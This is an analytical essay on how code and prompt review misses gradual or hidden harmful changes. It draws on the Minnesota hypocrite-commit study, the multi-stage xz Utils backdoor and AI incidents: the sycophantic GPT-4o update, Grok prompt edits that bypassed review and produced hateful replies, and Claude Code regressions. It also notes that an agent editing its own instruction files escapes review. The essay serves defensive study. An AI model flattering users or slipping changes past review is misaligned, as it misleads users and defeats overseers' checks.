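Wu and Lu (2020) report in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they sent kernel maintainers three faulty patches of fewer than five lines each. They say maintainers replied that all three looked good. Each time, the researchers immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one. If that account is right, only their warnings kept the flaws out of the kernel.

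The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, traced five patches in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). According to the board, the emails don't match the earlier account.

| Sent in August 2020 | First reply | What became of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | None listed | An incomplete fix, which the researchers said wasn't part of the study. The maintainer looked at it a few weeks later and ignored it, because developers knew by then that the name was false. |
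| 9 August | After about 7 hours | A copy of an earlier faulty patch. Maintainers quickly rejected it. |
| 20 August | After about 7 days | The maintainer accepted it. It was correct. |
| 20 August | After less than 5 hours | A reviewer saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored. |
| 21 August | After about 6 days | The driver's maintainer found it incorrect and suggested alternatives. The sender apologised. |

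The accepted patch, one of the five, was a valid improvement, although the researchers had meant it to be faulty and their paper presented it that way. They too lacked context and had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked.

The board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that review had worked as intended. In *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering* (Lu, 2021), the university team called the board's findings comprehensive, apart from one missing email address. The team now said that the study had involved four patches, one of them valid, and that review had stopped the faulty ones.

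The programme committee of IEEE S&P 2021, which had accepted the paper, was less sure that review had caught the bugs. It agreed that developers hadn't accepted the three faulty patches, but wrote that the reasons were "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". It also found the paper's description of the experiments ambiguous and in places misleading, and concluded that the experiments did not provide convincing evidence for the main claims.

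Three patches are too few to estimate a catch rate. If maintainers normally let half of such patches through, they would still stop three in a row one time in eight. Memory may also have contributed to the rejection of the 9 August patch, which copied one already notorious among kernel developers. One of them had built a conference talk around it. A newcomer reading only the diff wouldn't have had that advantage.

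The experiment also did not test a cumulative shift. Each patch was a single change meant to complete a flaw whose other conditions were already in the kernel. The study therefore provides evidence about whether reviewers can judge a change without seeing everything it interacts with, but not about whether they would notice a harmful direction in a long series of changes. One reader commenting on *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) asserted that a determined attacker could always chain together enough innocent-looking patches. That may be true, but nobody in this episode tried it.

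### The breach of trust and the second review

The researchers had not asked the kernel developers for permission, and they obtained a ruling from their university's ethics board only after the experiment. When Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, other researchers objected. A group of security professionals and academics argued in a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study appeared to be an experiment on human subjects. The ethics board decided that it was not, and the conference kept the paper.

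The dispute resumed in April 2021, when another member of the Minnesota group sent the kernel developers some poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were part of the same experiment and asked the community to stop accepting contributions from the university. Edge reported at the time that he was preparing to remove 190 of the university's earlier patches and had listed 68 more for manual checking. The university later said that the group had sent the April patches in good faith, as part of a different project, and that the August 2020 patches were the only ones of their kind.

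Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. They wrote that they had been wrong to experiment on the community without its knowledge, and that they didn't want others to copy their method. After a fuller investigation, the IEEE S&P committee found that the ethics board had not received enough detail about the experiments. The committee judged that the work broke established ethical guidelines, and that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less harmful. The maintainers also lost time, including one who patiently tried to teach an apparent beginner who already knew that the patch was bad.

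The second review that followed may be better evidence about ordinary code review than the experiment was. More than 80 developers helped recheck 435 commits, nearly all of them already in the kernel as honest work. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board sorted them as follows:

| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
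| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or removed them | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code they changed had gone | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 appear to include the valid patch from August 2020, which the maintainers removed because its author had used a false name. Even without it, about 15% of the commits had been wrong when maintainers first accepted them, and more than half of those errors were still undiscovered.

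The percentage won't apply everywhere. Most of these patches came from research projects that used automatic tools to find bugs, and an incorrect patch isn't necessarily dangerous. The second reviewers also had a strong reason to be suspicious, which probably made them more attentive, as the security instruction did in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. But these were small, well-meant changes that had already passed review in a project known for being strict, and a second review still found dozens of mistakes.

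The second look also took about two weeks and the time of some of the kernel's most experienced people. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, explained in a comment on Edge's article that maintainers can't do this routinely because a reviewer has to repeat the contributor's analysis to verify that a patch fixes a real problem. Maintainers therefore rely partly on trust. Rechecking an instruction file of a few hundred words would take far less work, even if a project did it every month.

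### Misconduct that grows slowly

The code experiments gave each reviewer a single change. Psychologists have used simpler tasks to test whether people judge a series of small changes more leniently than a sudden jump.

In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) ran four laboratory studies in which participants acted as auditors. In one task, participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar of coins. The estimates became inflated in small steps for some participants and in one abrupt jump for others. Participants were more likely to accept the inflated estimates when the change was gradual. Gino and Bazerman called this the slippery-slope effect and attributed at least part of it to a failure to notice the change.

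One would expect this pattern from a reviewer who compares each version only with the one before. However, journals have retracted other papers co-written by Gino because of problems with the data. Those retractions are a good reason not to rely on the 2009 studies until an independent team has repeated the experiment and published its data, though they don't show that anything is wrong with the studies. Readers may accept the finding on weaker evidence than it needs, because the explanation is plausible and the same result would follow from the arithmetic of thresholds.

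Results on people's own behaviour are mixed as well. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found that participants in a bribery game were more likely to commit serious corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they reached it step by step. Gradual steps therefore don't always make people more willing to accept a bad outcome. This doesn't contradict the auditor studies, because taking a bribe is different from approving someone else's conduct.

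An auditor in the coin game also had less information than someone reviewing instructions. A diff shows the old wording next to the new, and the contributor usually gives a reason for the change. The extra information could make a gradual change easier to notice, or the reason could make each edit easier to accept.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one group the four edits that removed the test rule, one at a time with their descriptions, and showing a second group the combined edit. If the first group approved the final result much more often, per-change review would have a measurable weakness for instructions as well as for numbers. A third group should see three harmless edits before the combined one, to check for fatigue, since the first group may approve more often because they are tired from reviewing several changes in a row.

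## What reviewers could see during the xz Utils backdoor

Each of the Minnesota patches was a single change. Someone using the name Jia Tan instead spent more than two years working on xz Utils, a small program that many Linux systems use to compress files. They then added a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. The backdoor reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, two popular distributions (ready-made collections of Linux software). It would have let its makers run commands on other people's servers without logging in. As far as anyone knows, they never used it.

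The programmer Russ Cox compiled *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) from public records. Lasse Collin, the long-standing maintainer of xz Utils, later reviewed Jia Tan's work and published his notes on the website of his Tukaani project. He also keeps a page of facts about the incident there under his username, Larhzu.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in retrospect. Jia Tan sent the patches to a public mailing list, and Collin decided which to accept. In February 2022 he merged the first commit under Jia Tan's name, which added some missing input checks. The 2024 paper *On the critical path to implant backdoors* lists a suspicious commit from November 2021 but leaves open whether it was related to the backdoor.

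In April 2022, someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's other patches. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that the project would make no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that his health limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Two weeks later a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked why he didn't hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

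The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the people who complained by email had almost no other presence online. They were probably false identities, although a system administrator quoted in the article acknowledged that their lack of presence could be a coincidence. The emails contained no code changes, so someone reviewing code changes had nothing to reject.

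By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could merge commits without anyone's approval. Collin still read much of the work, and his notes record a memory leak he fixed and a change he disliked and reversed a few days later. He twice gave in to harmless changes because Jia Tan kept asking for them. In May 2023, a mistake reached the main version because Collin's comments in a chat "came slightly too late". A maintainer who can merge before hearing objections can skip the review that GitHub's pull requests are meant to provide.

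*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that Jia Tan changed more lines of documentation and translation than of program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and took over announcements and releases. This work kept the project running, and a keen volunteer would have done the same.

### The main steps, one at a time

The table combines Cox's timeline with Collin's notes. It covers the changes that contributed to the backdoor or gave Jia Tan more control over the project.

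| Date and change | Who else dealt with it | What a reviewer would have seen | Harmless alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021: first patch | Collin and the mailing list | A settings file for text editors | Yes |
| November 2022: bug reports go to both maintainers | Collin made the change | A new shared email address | Yes |
| March 2023: reports from Google's automated bug-finding service go to Jia Tan | Cox names no reviewer | A maintainer updating contact details | Yes |
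| June 2023: patches from "Hans Jansen" | Collin merged them and rewrote part | A way to pick the fastest version of a routine at startup | Yes |
| July 2023: Google's service stops testing that feature | Cox names no reviewer | A plausible technical conflict | Possibly |
| January 2024: the website moves to GitHub | Collin presumably redirected the web address | A routine change of host | Yes |
| 23 February 2024: new test files | Nobody had to approve them | Unreadable data in a folder full of similar files | No, but it looked harmless |
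| 24 February 2024: version 5.6.0 | Distributions received it afterwards | Nothing in the repository, because the extra file was only in the download | No |
| Late February 2024: a check for a security feature | Collin is recorded as the committer | One stray character | No |
| 9 March 2024: replacement test files and version 5.6.1 | Nobody had to approve them | A message about making the files reproducible | No |

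The June 2023 patches are the clearest example of a useful change that later contributed to the harm, because the backdoor relied on the feature they added. Hans Jansen, who submitted them, had almost no other online presence and returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the newest xz. That looks suspicious, but Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were a genuine improvement or part of the plan.

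A reviewer could have rejected the feature without suspecting anybody. XZ Utils (2026), the project's release notes, records that the maintainers removed it in May 2024 because the speed gain was too small to justify the added complexity, and stresses that security wasn't the reason. Asking whether the change was worth having would therefore have been more useful here than asking whether it was dangerous.

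The test files were harder to judge. A compression program needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and a note in the folder had long explained that people had made many of them by hand. A reviewer could see that there were new files but couldn't read their contents. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that version 5.6.0 didn't use the files for any tests, which would have been a useful clue. But according to Collin's notes, a test script automatically tries to decompress whatever is in the folder, so the new files appeared to have a purpose.

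rra (2024), in *A few relevant quotes*, a comment on the news site LWN, suggests that reviewers should have asked how the files were made and requested instructions for making them again. Someone posting as "pizza" replied that they too had committed test files which outsiders would find mysterious, and that an overworked project can't solve its problems by giving the same people more work. Both points are fair. The question about the files would have been a good one, but somebody had to have the time to ask it and check the answer.

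The late-February commit is an example of a missed edit rather than drift, because the whole problem was in its diff. A stray full stop made a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, always fail. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the character, though he notes that someone could have forged the record of who made the commit.

By early March, people at Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, were seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan replaced the test files and released version 5.6.1. The release notes at the time described the errors as false reports caused by a bug. In a news report reproduced on downes.ca, a Fedora maintainer said they had worked with Jia Tan to fix the Valgrind problem. So a capable person saw a real symptom and accepted a harmless explanation from the contributor who had caused it.

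### Three failures that people run together

Some changes looked harmless because they did no harm on their own. The backdoor needed the startup feature, the hidden contents of the test files and a trigger that put those contents into the finished program. It also depended on code outside xz. Its target was OpenSSH, the program people use to log in to servers remotely, which doesn't use xz. But Debian and Fedora had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services on most of their machines, and systemd's library loaded xz's. Someone reviewing only xz would not have seen that connection, however careful they were.

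This is a failure of per-change review itself, similar to the charity example, in which donors' details leaked only after a third edit. But the xz case is thin evidence about cumulative shifts, despite its length. The startup feature is the only important piece that we know another maintainer examined and approved while it was harmless, and its author may have been honest. Most of the other early changes increased people's trust in Jia Tan without moving the program towards the final harm.

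The second failure was that a contributor, Jia Tan, gained the ability to merge commits alone. Nobody else had to approve the test files, so a better way of reading diffs would have helped only if another person had been required to read them. The usual remedy is to require a second approver, but xz had only one active maintainer before Jia Tan arrived, and the people demanding faster progress used that shortage to get Jia Tan promoted.

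An agent that can edit its own SOUL.md or memory is in a similar position from the first day, because it is both contributor and reviewer without having to earn anyone's trust. The same applies to an administrator whom GitHub exempts from a project's approval rule. Their changes can go unread even when they intend no harm.

Third, the released package contained a file that was not in the public repository. Developers usually publish a release as a *tarball*, a single archive that other people download and build. The xz tarballs normally included generated files that weren't in the repository, so an extra file was not unusual. In versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, one such file contained the trigger. Larhzu confirms that the trigger was never in the Git repository, so even someone who read every commit perfectly would have missed it.

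Jia Tan signed both tarballs, and the signatures were genuine. A signature shows whose key signed a package, but not whether its contents match the source that people reviewed. Collin had noticed wrong file permissions and ownership data in an earlier tarball, version 5.4.5. He compared it with a copy he had built, found no other differences and let the release go ahead. The check was sensible, and the tarball was clean. But as rra points out, an attacker who expects a check on the first release can wait for the next one.

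A project that reviews its AGENTS.md can have the same gap if the agent reads a different text from the one people approved. For example, a skill downloaded as a package may not match its public repository. The prompts xAI published for its Grok chatbot have also differed from the ones it was running. The remedy is to compare what the agent loads with what people reviewed.

### How Andres Freund found it

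Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed over several weeks that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. He also saw errors from Valgrind. With the new xz library installed, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund at first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the release of xz 5.6.0, and published his findings the next day.

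He found the backdoor by investigating how a program behaved, and read the changes only once he knew where to look. He also had a normal login time to compare against, without which 0.8 seconds would have meant little. He might not have noticed a backdoor that slowed logins less.

This case doesn't show that watching behaviour works better than reading changes. People learn about a backdoor only if somebody finds it. One that caused no slow logins or memory errors might still be in use, and one that a reviewer rejected as a bad patch might never make the news. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* expresses disbelief that this was the only such attempt. That seems a reasonable guess, but nobody can calculate a catch rate from one detected attempt without knowing how many there were in total.

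The case shows that a deliberate attack can follow a long record of good work, but it doesn't give reviewers a reliable way to recognise one. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an industry meeting on software security, concluded that they could infer a commit's intent only from its outcomes. Przymus and Durieux warn that many signs that look suspicious in hindsight, such as unusual amounts of time spent on the project, also fit skilled and enthusiastic volunteers.

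Users may even welcome the symptom of a shift in an agent's instructions. For example, an agent that has stopped running the full test suite will finish sooner.

### Collin's second look

Collin published a first draft of his review on 15 April 2024 and the finished version on 29 May, along with clean releases. The notes cover Jia Tan's commits month by month from December 2022, leaving out trivial ones and the folder of GitHub settings. Collin checked the translations separately. He also compared the repository with the tarballs Jia Tan made before 5.6.0, which contained no malicious content.

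Lasse Collin (Larhzu) counts eight malicious commits, all from 2024. He judged most of the other work acceptable, although he had to tidy some of it, and reviewing one test revealed an ordinary bug in the program. Cox credits Jia Tan with building version 5.4.2 in March 2023, but Collin says he built and signed the tarball himself and Jia Tan signed only the Git tag.

Some things that outsiders found suspicious had ordinary explanations. One commit drew attention because of its time zone, but Jia Tan had recorded it under Collin's name by agreement, since Collin had written much of it. Collin had requested a large, alarming-looking change to the decompression code, and he considers it good. That code also helped make the new release appealing. Nader (2024), in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, asked Ubuntu, another distribution, to adopt version 5.6.0 and reported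 that decompression was 60% faster in his tests on the most common type of processor.

Collin's knowledge made the review possible, but it also made the review less independent, because he was partly checking work he had supervised. Outsiders can't fully retrace what he saw at the time because some discussions were private. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the project after the backdoor was discovered, only five of whom had been active in the months before. A long-standing contributor also became a second maintainer.

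The project made later releases easier to check. According to XZ Utils, version 5.6.2 includes instructions for recreating one set of test files and drops two tests whose binary files were hard to reproduce. It also leaves some generated documents out of the tarball, so reviewers have fewer legitimate differences to look through. A project with an AI agent could likewise keep generated text out of the agent's instruction files, or at least record how to regenerate it.

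### What distributions changed

On 28 March 2024, Debian returned to an older version of xz, and Arch Linux began building xz from the Git repository instead of the tarball. Debian also stopped its build machines to reinstall them from a trusted version, in case the backdoor had spread to them.

Debian's developers then argued about whether comparing tarballs with Git would have prevented the incident. One packager wrote on the Debian mailing list (2024) that they routinely compared each tarball with the repository and had assumed that others had tools for this. In a related thread, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat doubted that using Git would have helped, because the attacker would have put the missing file there. In *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024) thought that nobody would have noticed the file in Git either, and that the mismatch between the tarball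 and the repository had made it easier to spot. Another reader replied that the attacker presumably kept the file out of Git because a commit would have been more visible.

That reply is plausible, though nobody knows what the attacker was thinking. Comparing the tarball with the repository would at least have revealed an unexpected file or forced the attacker to put it in the repository, where more people might have read it. It would not have helped reviewers understand the test files, which were already in the repository.

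By October 2025, Debian still had no system that required a package to match its Git repository. Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen explains in Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that 93% of Debian's source packages had a repository on its GitLab server, but nothing guaranteed that those repositories matched the uploaded packages. Tarballs from the original developers could also differ from their repositories, often for good reasons. The xz tarball still contained a lot of generated configuration, so a reviewer who compared it with Git would have to find any harmful difference among many expected ones.

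In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that new packages must now be reproducible before they can enter "testing", the version that becomes the next release, and that packages already there must not become less reproducible. Maintainers can request exceptions. As heise's *Debian 14* explains, a package is reproducible if building it from the same source in the same conditions always produces exactly the same program. The rule helps detect tampering during the build, but it does not compare the source in the tarball with the public repository, so a tarball with an extra file can pass as long as it produces the same program every time.

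## Incidents at AI companies: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Code

xz Utils depended on one unpaid maintainer. AI companies have paid reviewers, automated tests and large numbers of users, yet OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all had to withdraw changes that passed or bypassed their checks. Each company later explained what had happened. The explanations are unusually detailed, but the companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

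### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early use could see that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

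The fault was in the model, not in its instructions. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch.

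The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually". One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

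An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 1.25 points. The net effect on the answer's score is -1.75 points with one change, -0.5 with two and +0.75 with all three, at which point training starts to encourage flattery. Someone who tested each change alone would find a model that still avoided flattery. OpenAI hasn't published figures like these, or a test of the update with one change left out. It wrote only that each change "may have played a part", so the combined effect is plausible but unproven.

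OpenAI did test the finished combination, which is more than most projects do with an instruction file. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

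The best warning came from expert testers who tried the model by hand. Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model. Users' approval, which had helped cause the problem, also helped justify the launch through the A/B test. That test deserved less weight than it got, because people tend to like a model that flatters them.

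OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

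### Goblins in three generations of models

A slower and sillier change followed when OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the habit "crept in subtly" over several releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look especially alarming at the time.

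With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger and staff looked for a cause. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as those in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward signal for this personality had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the models' own answers for training.

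OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex.

The goblin incident is closer to gradual drift than the GPT-4o update, which arrived all at once. Each release mentioned goblins only somewhat more often than the last, and staff needed several releases to see a trend. But the cause was a single reward signal, not a series of edits, and an occasional mention of a goblin does little harm. The fix also left an odd line in a coding agent's instructions. A newcomer shortening the prompt without knowing the line's history would have good reason to delete it.

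### Grok's missing review and missing text

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Its incidents in 2025 did involve instructions. In an early one, an employee changed the system prompt in a way that made Grok ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading false information, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. heise and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) both date this to February 2024. That is probably a slip for 2025, since VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, from May 2025, mentions similar complaints "earlier this year".

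In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison quotes a since-deleted post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin, apparently about the same edit. Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok began commenting on "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place, and the problem lasted several hours. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had "circumvented" the company's review of prompt changes.

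xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change, add checks to stop employees editing the prompt without review, and have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person, show the exact edit or explain how it had bypassed review.

The May edit could well have been deliberate, but it was a single unreviewed change, like an administrator deleting the test rule. xAI already had a review rule and somebody ignored it, so the company needed a technical barrier that keeps an unapproved prompt from going live.

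*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI edited Grok's prompt on Monday 7 July. The new version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. A version from two months earlier had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. The later version goes further in the same direction, but two versions are too few to establish a trend, and xAI may have wanted Grok to behave differently.

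At about 11 that night, xAI updated code "upstream" of Grok, meaning code that runs before the model gets its text. The update reactivated a set of retired instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed bad responses that morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before they disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

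To find the cause, xAI used *ablation*, which means removing one part, such as a line of a prompt, to measure its effect. It blamed three lines. The first described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. xAI explained that in a thread that already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to go along with the earlier posts instead of refusing.

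The lines about tone and engagement would look ordinary in the instructions of almost any chatbot that writes on social media. They became dangerous when Grok was replying to extremists, and perhaps only alongside the line about giving offence. xAI hasn't published results for each line, so outsiders can't tell whether any one line would have been enough on its own. It also didn't disclose what checks the update passed. A reviewer looking at the code change might have seen no instructions, since the retired text already existed elsewhere.

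Willison then looked for the blamed text in the history of the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May, and the line about political correctness was not there. People who had accepted xAI's public invitation to review every change could not have caught it, just as reading every commit in xz's repository would not have revealed the extra file in its release. Willison called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

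xAI reported that it had removed the retired code, restructured the system and started publishing the new prompt. A few days later it edited Grok 4's prompts again, this time with public commits. One told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and preferences, and to avoid searching X or the web in such cases. xAI later added ", even when asked" to the end, as Willison (2025) noted. That is a three-word diff, but it means that a user's request for a search no longer makes a difference.

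By November 2025, xAI's public repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and two other uses, according to the Future of Life Institute. But in April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its user-facing chat systems. Either xAI had stopped maintaining its repository or Willison didn't count it.

### Three changes to Claude Code that looked like one

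In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse but described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Reason for it | In force (2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Long waits that made the program seem frozen | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
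| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | Faster and cheaper return to a session | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | A new model that wrote too much | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first the reports were hard to tell from ordinary complaints, and neither use by its staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

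The three changes to Claude Code did not build up into one bad agent, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes them as overlapping. By Anthropic's dates, the effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for less than two weeks, and the length limit arrived six days after Anthropic had fixed the bug. The overlap was mainly in the complaints, which made each cause harder to find. A project that edits its agent's instructions every few days could have the same difficulty, because there may be no single date on which things went wrong.

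Anthropic's review had revealed the trade-off in the new default effort setting. Tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and a notice in the program explained the change. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it and reversed the change after enough of them objected.

The caching bug passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and a period of use by staff. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each edit. A change meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, instead cleared it at every later turn, and the model kept working with less and less memory of its reasons. Two unrelated experiments inside the company helped hide the bug, and finding its cause took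 more than a week.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty pull requests again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the other repositories involved, but missed it with the older Opus 4.6. This supports the idea that reviewers miss flaws because they can't see what a change interacts with. But the test covered only one bug, in code Anthropic already knew was faulty, and the company didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

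### The length limit

The third change is the most relevant here because it was an edit to plain-English instructions. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor, so it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file. The line also limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

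Understandably, nobody objected to the line, which was clear, solved a real problem and included an exception for difficult tasks. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran and released it with the new model on 16 April.

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line that set a word limit on 20 April. It concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not explain why. Anthropic had earlier noted that Opus 4.7 does better on hard problems when it writes at length, so the word limit may also have cut useful working.

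Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or the other prompt changes, give the number of tasks, or say whether 3% meant percentage points, all of which would help outsiders judge the drop. If a company runs enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance. This drop appeared with two models, which makes chance less likely, but the models were from the same family and faced the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent.

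According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that instructions about brevity remained in the prompt after the withdrawal. The user and Anthropic could both be right, because the complaint quotes the words "short and concise", which don't appear in the line that Anthropic withdrew, so it may concern a different instruction. Outsiders have trouble checking because Anthropic publishes the prompt for its chat apps but not the one for Claude Code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the interviewer tells two of the product's developers that he has to intercept the program's traffic to read the prompt.

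### Anthropic's new controls

Anthropic announced that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would continue the line-by-line ablations, and it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable would also get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

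Line-by-line ablation works well for detecting harm that occurs only when several lines are present together. Suppose an agent completes 80% of a set of tasks with neither of two lines in its prompt, 80% with either one alone, and 77% with both. Removing either line from the full prompt brings the score back to 80%, so the test identifies both lines. In the charity's case, removing any one of the three edits would have stopped the leak.

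The method fails when two lines do the same harm. If either line alone lowers the score to 77%, removing one at a time changes nothing, and both appear harmless. A tester would have to remove them together. The method is also weak at detecting small effects that add up. Twenty lines that each lower the score by 0.15% would lower it by 3% together, but even a 3% drop takes many tasks to detect, and testing one line at a time would be very unlikely to detect a drop of 0.15%.

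The broad evaluations could catch such a cumulative shift if Anthropic compared each new prompt with a fixed older one, but the company hasn't said whether it does.

As one of its new controls, Anthropic added an instruction to its own CLAUDE.md to keep changes meant for one model from applying to others. The file is a reasonable place for it because agents write much of the company's code, but people can edit that file a few lines at a time too.

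Claude Code's developers told Willison that, by July 2026, a code owner had to approve every pull request that touched its system prompt. Cat Wu, who works on the product, acknowledged that the team didn't have "complete confidence" that a prompt change would improve results. The team's evaluations began by checking whether Claude fixes bugs and passes tests. The team was adding tests for annoying behaviour, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue, but these didn't yet cover everything.

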